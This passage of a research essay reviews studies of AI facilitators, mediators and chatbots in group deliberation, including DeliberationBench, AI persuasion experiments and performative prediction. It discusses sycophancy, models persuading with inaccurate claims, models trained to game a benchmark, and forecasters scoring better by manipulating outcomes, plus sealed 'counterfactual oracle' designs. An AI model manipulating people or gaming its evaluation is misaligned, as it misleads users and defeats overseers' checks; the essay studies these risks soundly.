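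The new facilitator wrote 29% fewer words than the expert-designed ones in the first set. Participants' average friction rating fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. Fewer groups agreed unanimously on a charity, 83.8% compared with 88.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the learned rules was to ask questions instead of suggesting numerical splits that could anchor the group, which fits the explanation from the earlier charity experiments.

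The trial can't show whether either facilitator steered the groups. Liu and colleagues did not assign people randomly between the two sets, and they describe no groups without a facilitator. For the charity task, they measured success by whether a group agreed, not by which charity it chose. In the open discussions, people moved towards the policy under discussion by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with each facilitator. Discussion alone might have caused this shift, but so might a bias in the Gemini model that both facilitators ran on.

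Facilitators appear better at producing agreement in simulated groups than in live ones. In *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), agreement among simulated negotiators with firm positions rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed for social skill and by 7.01% with a generic one. These negotiators had much more to disagree about than people choosing charities, so the results don't contradict the live experiments. But language models played the negotiators, and another model scored their agreement. Faster agreement also raises the score, so a mediator could score very well by persuading everyone to accept one party's preferred contract.

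### The reply that human chairs steer too

A defender of these systems can fairly reply that people who run meetings have always influenced the results. A chair can call on a friend first, or end the discussion when her side is ahead. Even a well-meaning mediator adds ideas. Hale and Gratch reproduce a dispute over a basketball jersey in which the human mediator suggested that the buyer return it for a refund, although a return wasn't among the issues the two sides had been given to settle. Both sides then included a return in their offers, but the negotiation still failed.

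Members also influence each other when nobody chairs the discussion. In one of the unfacilitated charity discussions, a member called Lion told the others how he or she had split the money, and within about a minute the whole group had adopted exactly that split. An unfacilitated group is a useful comparison, but its decision doesn't show what the members would decide if nobody influenced them.

The existing experiments don't show whether models steer groups more than human chairs do. Parisi and colleagues left out human facilitators because hardly anyone would hire one for a five-minute meeting. That is reasonable for a quick team meeting but not for a citizens' assembly, which normally has trained facilitators. In the Habermas Machine study, members read a human mediator's statement and the machine's in the same round, so the study can't separate their effects on opinion. Hale and Gratch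 compared an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator, and recorded how well each side did, but their human mediators were novices and a language model always played the buyer.

A better test would randomly assign groups to an experienced human chair, a model or no chair, and give them all the same question and briefing. Researchers would record members' opinions beforehand, then compare the groups' final decisions and levels of agreement. Each human chair and each of several models would need to run many groups, so that researchers could distinguish the chair's influence from chance differences in group membership.

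Studies should report both how far a typical chair moves a group and whether chairs tend to move their groups in the same direction. Suppose 100 human chairs each move their group by five points, half of them to the left and half to the right, so the average decision across the groups doesn't change. If one model moves all 100 groups five points to the left, the average moves by five points, even though the model has no more influence in any one room than a human chair. Human chairs may share biases too, especially if the same organisation trained them, so their errors won't necessarily cancel out. But a city that replaces many chairs with one model loses whatever protection their differences provided.

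## Whether talking to a model moves people as deliberation does

A model that changes people's opinions may do no harm if it moves them the way a good discussion would have. Suppose a woman opposes ranked-choice voting, talks to a chatbot about it for ten minutes and ends up supporting it. How worrying that is depends partly on what she would have thought after a weekend of discussion with other citizens. Nobody can find that out for one person, but Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to compare the average effects of chatbot conversations and group deliberation across many proposals.

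### Comparing chats with polls

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three were America in One Room events, on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting rules. The fourth was the American part of the Meta Community Forum, on how AI chatbots should behave. Each poll had between 393 and 962 American participants.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and had each rate, from 0 to 10, the proposals on one of twelve topics. About three quarters discussed that topic with one of six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest, the control group, chatted with a model about travel. Afterwards everyone rated the proposals again. The policy chats lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the model had changed their views.

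The models had no instructions to argue for any position. In the policy chats, their only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. A prewritten opening message, which participants could edit, asked the model to be a discussion partner.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in rating after a chat with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the chats, both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for the Meta proposals (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no sign of this pattern (p = 0.46 and 0.26). That group also answered the questions twice and talked to a model, so neither of these is likely to explain the match between chats and polls.

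The travel group is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Only about 85 of its members rated each proposal, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and any pattern was harder to detect. Finding a significant correlation in one group and a non-significant one in the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. To show that, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two correlations directly.

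### How close the match is

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no relationship, not how strong the relationship is. As a rough guide, with about 30 independent proposals in each set, correlations a little above 0.4 would produce these p-values in a simple test. The shifts in the polls would then account for about a fifth of the variation in the shifts after chats. Proposals on the same topic probably move together, so the true figures could be quite different. Hewitt and colleagues also found significant correlations within subgroups defined by party and by initial opinion.

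The underlying match is probably closer than the measured one, because both sets of averages contain noise. A few hundred people rated each proposal, and a different few hundred would have produced somewhat different averages. If this noise is random, it weakens the correlation:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{poll}} \times R_{\text{chat}}}$$

Each $R$ is a reliability, the share of variation in the measured shifts that reflects real differences between proposals. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the polls and 0.5 for the chats, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.44.

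Even if shifts after chats correlated perfectly with shifts in the polls, the two could still differ in direction. In this invented example, the last column adds half a point to every shift after a chat, as might happen if the model tended to make people more agreeable to any proposal.

| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Shift after a chat | Shift after a chat with an agreeable model |
|---|---|---|---|
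| A | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The shifts in both sets of chats correlate almost perfectly with those in the poll, because adding the same amount to every shift leaves a correlation unchanged. But the agreeable model makes people slightly more favourable to proposal B, which lost a point in the poll. A benchmark should therefore also report how often the chat and poll shifts have opposite signs, and the average difference between them.

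Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models changed people's beliefs, which they consider mildly reassuring. But only about 43 people discussed each of the twelve topics with each model, so the study could have missed quite large differences. If the models really are that similar, switching to a competitor's model wouldn't protect anyone from a bias the models share.

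Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. This was sensible, but immigration produced some of the most dramatic changes of opinion in Dallas. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a chat would have moved Republicans as far on undocumented immigrants as a weekend of deliberation with Democrats did.

### Opinions didn't draw together

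The average shifts looked similar, but the spread of people's ratings (the standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale in the polls and rose after chats, by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the Meta proposals. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after chats (+0.03, p = 0.71).

Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a model praises a wealth tax supporter's concern for fairness and an opponent's concern for investment, both may become more confident in their views. But the researchers didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that each user in a chat chooses the questions, so two users may get quite different information. In a poll, a dozen people with different opinions hear the same arguments, including ones they would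 never have asked for.

The chats may not have caused the wider spread. The change did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so something about the survey or the participants might explain it.

The polls' narrowing may not be entirely due to deliberation either. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2023 Meta forum in all four countries where it took place. On a typical question, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated, but also by 5.8% in a control group that only answered the survey twice. At an earlier Meta forum, held in 32 countries in 2022, opinions narrowed more in the control group (6.8%) than among people who deliberated (4.0%). Disagreement rose on 28 of the 71 questions after deliberation, but on only two in the control group.

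Convergence isn't a reliable sign of good deliberation. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 21 deliberative polls and found only a faint tendency for views within small groups to converge. They distinguish two ways discussion changes minds. People may weigh the arguments, which could bring them together or drive them apart, or seek approval and avoid disagreement, which usually brings them together. Someone talking alone with a chatbot has no other participants to please, so the absence of conformity could partly explain why views don't converge.

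One of the main hopes for deliberation is that people will learn why the other side thinks as it does. The polls in the benchmark brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chats did not, even though they moved average opinion in roughly the same directions as the polls did.

Deliberation can also change people's minds without changing the average opinion or the spread of opinions. For example, two supporters of a carbon tax might become opponents after hearing a farmer, while two opponents become supporters after hearing an engineer. Goyal and colleagues measure this reshuffling with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if everybody keeps their place in the ranking from most opposed to most in favour, and falls as people trade places. In the 2023 forum, τ was 0.33 among people who deliberated and 0.39 in the control group. This means that about 34% of pairs of participants switched order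 after deliberating, compared with 31% of pairs in the control group, who only answered the survey twice. DeliberationBench could report the same measure for chats, since it surveys each person before and after.

### Whether matching shifts make the influence desirable

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the match suggests the models' effects are "broadly epistemically desirable", meaning roughly that they are good for people's thinking. They argue that a deliberative poll changes opinions through information, reflection and discussion with people who disagree, so if a chat moves people in similar directions, that is some reason to think it works by similar means.

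Alternatively, the polls and the models may simply convey the same facts. A briefing booklet on baby bonds and a chatbot may both mention what the scheme would cost, and people may become less keen when they find out. This explanation would be harmless, since people would have a good reason to change their minds. But it would mean that the chat resembles the booklet rather than the discussion, and in earlier polls people who received only the information changed their views little. Perhaps people learn more from a model they can question than from a booklet. A third group that read only the original briefing would help to settle this.

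The models' training data may also have included the polls' results. Stanford had published results from these events, and accounts of why participants changed their minds, before the companies released the models. A model trained on reports that support for baby bonds collapsed in Dallas might put more weight on the objections. Exposure to a result doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it, as the Shin-Kori simulations showed, but a match on polls held after a model's training would be much more convincing.

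More fundamentally, a model can move people in the same direction as deliberation does, but by very different means. If a model falsely told people that baby bonds would double their income tax, support would fall, as it did in Dallas, and the benchmark would count this as a success. In a blog post on the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that models could move users in the right direction through faulty arguments or a one-sided account. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model gives people true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

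The polls are also an imperfect standard. Organisers choose what goes into the briefing, and Kroner Dale and colleagues have to assume that another random sample wouldn't have changed its mind very differently. A chat could be better than the poll, for example if the model supplied a fact that the briefing had left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore want researchers to investigate large disagreements between chat and poll one at a time instead of automatically blaming the model.

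The benchmark is therefore much better at revealing a problem than at showing that there is none. If chats had moved people in the opposite direction from the polls on most proposals, that would have needed an explanation. A moderate positive correlation rules out that kind of failure for these models and topics, but it is too weak to support a general conclusion that the models' influence is good for people.

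### A model told to persuade

The result also depends on what the models were told to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave models a side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged messages with a model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

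The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. The models moved people 4.6 points further. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

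The models seem to have beaten the debaters mainly by making more claims. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

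Something different seems to move people in a deliberative poll. In an online poll at American colleges, Goyal and colleagues found that a group's opinion tended to follow the side that speakers supported, and more strongly when the speakers gave examples or anecdotes. Whether the speakers offered anything new made no detectable difference. The two studies measured different things, and the link in the college poll may not be causal, but they suggest that a rapid stream of claims is less effective than a well-supported point.

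In the persuasion study, the prompt set the direction of the influence. A model instructed to argue for baby bonds would push against the result in Dallas, where support for the proposal fell 30 percentage points, while the same model instructed to argue against them would appear to match that result. A good score on DeliberationBench therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and a campaign or company that changes the instructions can't rely on the old score.

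The two experiments differed in their models, questions and countries, so they can't show how much of the difference in influence comes from the instructions. However, Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts they measured as modest compared with those in earlier studies where researchers told models to persuade. A better experiment would instruct the same model to discuss, argue for or argue against proposals from a single poll, and compare the results of all three instructions with the poll's results.

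Both kinds of influence also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. PolicyEd, an educational site, reports that the participants in America in One Room had mostly returned to their earlier policy views after a year. DeliberationBench compares opinions measured straight after a chat with opinions measured straight after a poll, so it could miss a difference between the two in which opinion changes last.

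### Using the benchmark on new models

Kroner Dale and colleagues would like developers to report DeliberationBench results when they release a model, but they warn against training models to score well on it and don't consider a correlation of one ideal. The persuasion experiments show why the warning matters. The easiest way for a model to score well would be to learn what positions the poll participants ended up holding and argue for them with whatever claims work best, which is the behavior the benchmark is supposed to detect.

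New models come out faster than researchers can recruit thousands of people to talk to them. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore plan to test each release on simulated users first, and to run an experiment with people only if the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation against human data, and that validation will need to be demanding. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares how people and persona agents change their answers after reading the same briefing. On questions about outgroups (people whom respondents see as different from themselves), the human participants became more moderate, while agents based on GPT-5.1 moved the opposite way.

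An error like that could cause a false alarm, but the only harm would be an unnecessary experiment. A false all-clear would be worse, because nobody would run the experiment that could expose it. To estimate how often false all-clears happen, the researchers would have to test a random sample of the releases that pass the simulation on people.

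## Testing a forecast that can affect its own outcome

If a group sees a forecast of its own decision, the forecaster can seem to understand the group better than it does. Suppose that 50% of a citizens' panel would support a new tram line if nobody told them what to expect. If the organisers announce a forecast, some members move towards it, so a forecast of $p$ leads to final support of

$$g(p) = 0.5 + 0.3\,(p - 0.5)$$

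Suppose a forecaster predicts that a panel will end with 70% support for a proposal. If the forecast is kept secret, support ends at 50% and she is wrong by 20 points. If the organisers announce it, support ends at 56% and she is wrong by 14. Her error falls by almost a third because the forecast influenced the panel, although she knows no more about the panel than before.

The table shows what happens to the same forecast if members react more strongly, or react against it.

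| How members respond to the forecast | Final support | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Move 30% as far in the opposite direction | 44% | 26 |
| Ignore it | 50% | 20 |
| Move 30% of the way towards it | 56% | 14 |
| Move 90% of the way towards it | 68% | 2 |
| Adopt it completely | 70% | 0 |

In the last row, she could have announced any number and been right. Her record would look the same as that of a forecaster who understood the panel perfectly and had no influence on it. In the first row, she looks like a worse forecaster than she is. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a similar case in public health, in which a disease forecast prompts drastic measures and then appears to have been wrong.

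### When a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, replied that a forecaster can allow for this reaction. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, a number $p$ for which $g(p) = p$, where $g(p)$ is the outcome when $p$ is published.

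Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that at least one forecast will match its own outcome if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Support for the tram line can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a forecast of 0% leads to support of at least 0%, and a forecast of 100% leads to support of at most 100%. If support changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

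For the tram panel, the only correct public forecast is 50%, which is also what the panel would have decided by itself. In other cases, these two figures can differ. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) reports a simulation of fictional companies whose profits were 70% of what they would otherwise have been, plus 60% of whatever an AI system predicted. If a company would have earned $100 million without a forecast, announcing that figure raises its profit to $130 million, so a forecast that would have been correct in private is $30 million too low in public. The correct public forecast is $175 million, which is $75 million more than the company would have earned without a forecast.

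There may also be several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. If the newspaper keeps changing its forecast to match the risk it has just created, it ends at 10% when it starts at 50%, and at 90% when it starts at 70%.

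A mediator can be in the same position. In the earlier example about votes at 16, the group would have endorsed either of two statements. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) states that choosing among several self-consistent answers "is an act".

The 1954 proofs show only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster must know how people will respond in order to find it, including how much they will believe her. If investors gave the AI system's predictions half as much weight, the correct public forecast for the company would be $100 million instead of $175 million.

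Palacio-Vera's model divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. In a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even if a correct private one isn't. So a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster couldn't have predicted what people would have done without it. This is a particular worry for deliberation because people who care about agreeing with their group will often be trackers.

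Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a simple case in which every forecast is wrong by one percentage point. The real chance of an event becomes one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. Supporters of a proposal might cause this by working a little harder when they seem to be losing and relaxing when they seem to be ahead.

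### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study forecasts of this kind as performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank's model predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, so the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

In simplified notation, let $R(p, q)$ be the expected penalty for forecasting $p$ when people have reacted to an announcement of $q$. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good forecast:

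$$\text{stable: } p = \arg\min_{p'} R(p', p) \qquad\qquad \text{optimal: } p = \arg\min_{p'} R(p', p')$$

A forecast is stable if no other number would have better fitted the results that followed its announcement. It is optimal if no other forecast would have received a lower penalty had it been announced instead. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that stability is much easier to check. A forecaster can check it using the results of a single announcement, but to confirm that a forecast is optimal, she would have to know how people would have reacted to every other forecast.

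Developers often retrain a model on the results of its earlier predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable forecast if people's reactions are mild enough and the penalty has a suitable shape. For the tram panel, successive forecasts would be 70%, 56% and 51.8%, approaching 50%, which is the right answer. For the company, they would be $100 million, $130 million and $148 million, approaching $175 million. These forecasts become more accurate each round but move further from what the company would have earned by itself.

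Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine on the reactions of groups that had used earlier versions. In principle, a mediator trained this way could become very good at predicting how people respond to the kind of statement it writes and still not learn what they would have concluded without it.

A penalty for inaccuracy can give a forecaster a reason to influence the outcome. Suppose a council will either pass or reject the tram line, with a 60% chance of passing if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast moves this chance 30% of the way towards the forecast. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the plan passes and 0 if it fails. If she honestly announces 60%, her expected penalty is 0.240. If she announces 67.5% instead, the chance of passing rises to 62.25% and her expected penalty falls to 0.238.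 Her forecast is now about five points too high, but she gains more from making the result easier to predict than she loses by exaggerating.

The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score if it can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for every rule that strictly rewards honesty in this sense, a forecaster who can influence the outcome can sometimes score better by being dishonest. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that such rules can reward manipulation, and constructs others that don't. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the best-scoring forecast almost honest when there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, but prove that this is impossible with more than two. A group writing its own recommendations has far more than two possible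 outcomes.

Forecasters are often judged by their calibration as well. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn from experience to make calibrated forecasts however people react to them, without knowing the reaction in advance. This partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection. But the algorithm needs many cases, because the guaranteed limit on its error shrinks only with the square root of their number, and deliberative polls are rare.

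Calibration also doesn't rule out a very uninformative forecast. In Perdomo's example where no single forecast is correct, the forecaster can announce 50% half the time and very slightly more than 50% the other half, and be right on average. But her expected squared penalty is about 0.25, the highest she could get. If she announced 0%, the event would have only a 1% chance of happening and her expected penalty would be 0.01. A system trained only to minimise that penalty would learn to announce near-certain forecasts that people then make come true. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already found cases in which retraining leads to the stable forecast with the highest possible penalty.

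### Why the winning draft is overrated

A mediator that writes many drafts and picks the one with the highest predicted rating is likely to overestimate how much people will like it, even if the mediator has no influence on them. Suppose it writes 32 drafts that members would all rate 5 out of 7. Its predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point. The draft it picks will usually be one whose predicted rating is much too high.

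On average, the largest of 32 such errors is about 2.07 standard deviations above zero. The mediator would therefore predict a score of about 6 for its chosen draft, but members would still give it a 5. With 16 drafts, the number used in the Habermas Machine's main experiments, the average overestimate would be about 1.77 standard deviations.

Selection is more useful when the drafts' true ratings differ. If those ratings also have a standard deviation of half a point, the winner's true rating averages about 5.7 and its predicted rating about 6.5. The mediator picks a better draft than average but overestimates the improvement by a factor of two. A misunderstanding that affects all the predictions equally doesn't change which draft wins, so selection adds less to the error, but the error from the misunderstanding remains.

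The Habermas Machine counts predicted rankings instead of averaging ratings, so these figures don't apply to it exactly. But a draft can still win its simulated election because the reward model has overrated it for enough members. Developers can check for this by showing members a few drafts chosen at random alongside the winner. If the predictions are accurate for the random drafts but too high for the winners, selection is probably the cause. Tessler and colleagues mention that the machine could show members several of the top candidates, but those are also selected using the reward model's predictions.

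The mediator's influence on members can hide this error. If the mediator tells members that it expects them to rate the statement 6, some who would have rated it 5 may choose 6 to be agreeable. The prediction then looks more accurate because announcing it changed the ratings.

### Sealed forecasts

To find out what a forecaster knows about a group, organisers can have its forecast recorded before the deliberation and kept from everyone involved, including themselves. If they read that nobody on the tram panel will mention disabled passengers, they may invite a speaker who does, and the forecast will fail because they acted on it. An outside body could hold the forecast until the final survey. Keeping it sealed also removes the incentive to exaggerate, because an unread forecast can't help bring about the outcome it predicts.

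Organisers can also measure the forecast's influence by running many groups and announcing the forecast to a random half of them. If the forecast is 70% support for the tram line, and final support averages 50% in the groups that don't hear it and 56% in those that do, then announcing it moved support 6 points, or 30% of the way from 50% to 70%. If final support has a standard deviation of 20 points between groups, organisers need about 175 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

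Some AI safety researchers have proposed building this kind of secrecy into the system. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system that occasionally hides its answer from its users. Its designers reward it only for predicting what happens when nobody reads the answer, so a self-fulfilling prophecy does not increase its reward. In the simulation with the fictional companies, the researchers trained the system only on hidden answers and measured its error separately for hidden and public answers.

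*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that a prediction that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong situation once somebody does. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a published forecast to come true, as the company example shows. It matters much less when testing whether a system can anticipate a group's own conclusion, because the test concerns what the group would conclude without the forecast. A council could also treat the forecast as advice about what its residents would conclude on their own, as long as it didn't show them the forecast before they deliberated.

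Jang and colleagues came close to this design with the Shin-Kori poll. Their simulations could not have influenced the panel, which had finished years earlier, but the models had already been exposed to the result. Hewitt and colleagues also used completed polls for DeliberationBench. A forecast must be made in advance to rule out both influence on the outcome and prior exposure to it.

The Habermas Machine's predicted rankings are secret too, but they affect the outcome because they determine which statements members read. To test a mediator with a sealed forecast, researchers could have it predict what a group would conclude without its help, then let the group deliberate that way. If the forecast is a text, members could say afterwards whether it matches their conclusion, without being told where it came from.

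### Random assignment and shared opinions

A mediator can't do its job in secret, so measuring its effect requires similar groups that have a different mediator or none. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any systematic difference in their decisions is due to the mediator. Some groups should also answer the surveys without deliberating, because people's answers can change when they see a question twice. Simulations need the same control. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol's agents changed 16% of their answers when asked again without having said anything in between.

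The charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues are the clearest use of random assignment, but they had no human facilitators, partly because facilitators differ from one another and a single model gives a cleaner comparison of styles. But a city choosing between a model and its own staff needs to know about those differences. Hale and Gratch's experiment comes closest to the full comparison, although it covered two-party disputes. The Habermas Machine's comparison with human mediators had only 75 groups, too few to detect a shift of a few points in what groups decided.

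Another design is to give several mediators the same set of members' opinions and compare the statements they write. Because the opinions are identical, any difference comes from the mediators. Bakker and colleagues, Tessler and colleagues and the Habermolt researchers have used this design, mainly to find out which statements members or model judges preferred.

The same data could show how much a mediator can steer the group. Researchers would ask each member which statements they would sign, then count how many incompatible statements the whole group would accept. Suppose ten mediators produce five different plans that everyone would accept, including a trial of lowering the voting age to 16 and more political education. Whoever picks the mediator then has considerable power over the result. The choice hardly matters if the mediators produce ten wordings of one compromise. Running one mediator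 several times on the same opinions would show how much of this variety is due to chance.

### Surveys weeks later

If a mediator only puts into words what members already think, they should still agree with the statement a month later. Some may return to their earlier views if they agreed because the text was well written or everyone else seemed happy. A later survey can help distinguish these cases, but only if it also covers groups without the mediator. Even then it is not conclusive, because the effects of steering can last and people can forget a good argument.

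America in One Room and the persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues both surveyed participants again months later. The main studies of mediators and facilitators, including the Habermas Machine and charity task studies, measured opinions only at the time of the experiment.

### Scoring against simple rules and people

A forecast that misses by five points is impressive if opinion moved by 30 and useless if it didn't move at all. Researchers should therefore compare each forecast with the assumption that nothing will change after the first survey. If there is a second survey after the briefing, they can use that as well, to test separately whether the forecaster can predict the effect of the discussion. A simple score is

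$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's average error}}{\text{average error of the no-change rule}}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that does no better than the no-change rule scores 0. The errors must be averaged over many proposals, because the rule was almost exactly right in the Shin-Kori poll but would have failed badly on baby bonds in Dallas.

Current simulations may do poorly on this measure because they make little use of a group's initial opinions, even though the first survey is some of the best information a forecaster has. Jang and colleagues ran discussions among six agents who all started on one side, all started on the other, or were evenly split. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended with much the same opinions, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start.

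Researchers should also choose a model on one set of polls and score it on another, because the best of six models on one poll was probably lucky as well as good. A mediator's best-looking draft is overrated for the same reason. If the organisers release each person's answers, researchers can also check whether the forecaster predicted who would change sides. Jang and colleagues could compare only overall percentages for the surveys after the first, because the Korean commission hadn't released individual answers from them.

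Human forecasters are a harder benchmark than a simple rule. Moderators who have run many such events might predict the result quite well from the briefing booklet and the first survey. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Hewitt and colleagues included people's forecasts of the results in their main comparisons. Such forecasts would be easy to collect, but they also have to be sealed. A moderator who has predicted 70% support and then chairs the discussion could make her own forecast come true.
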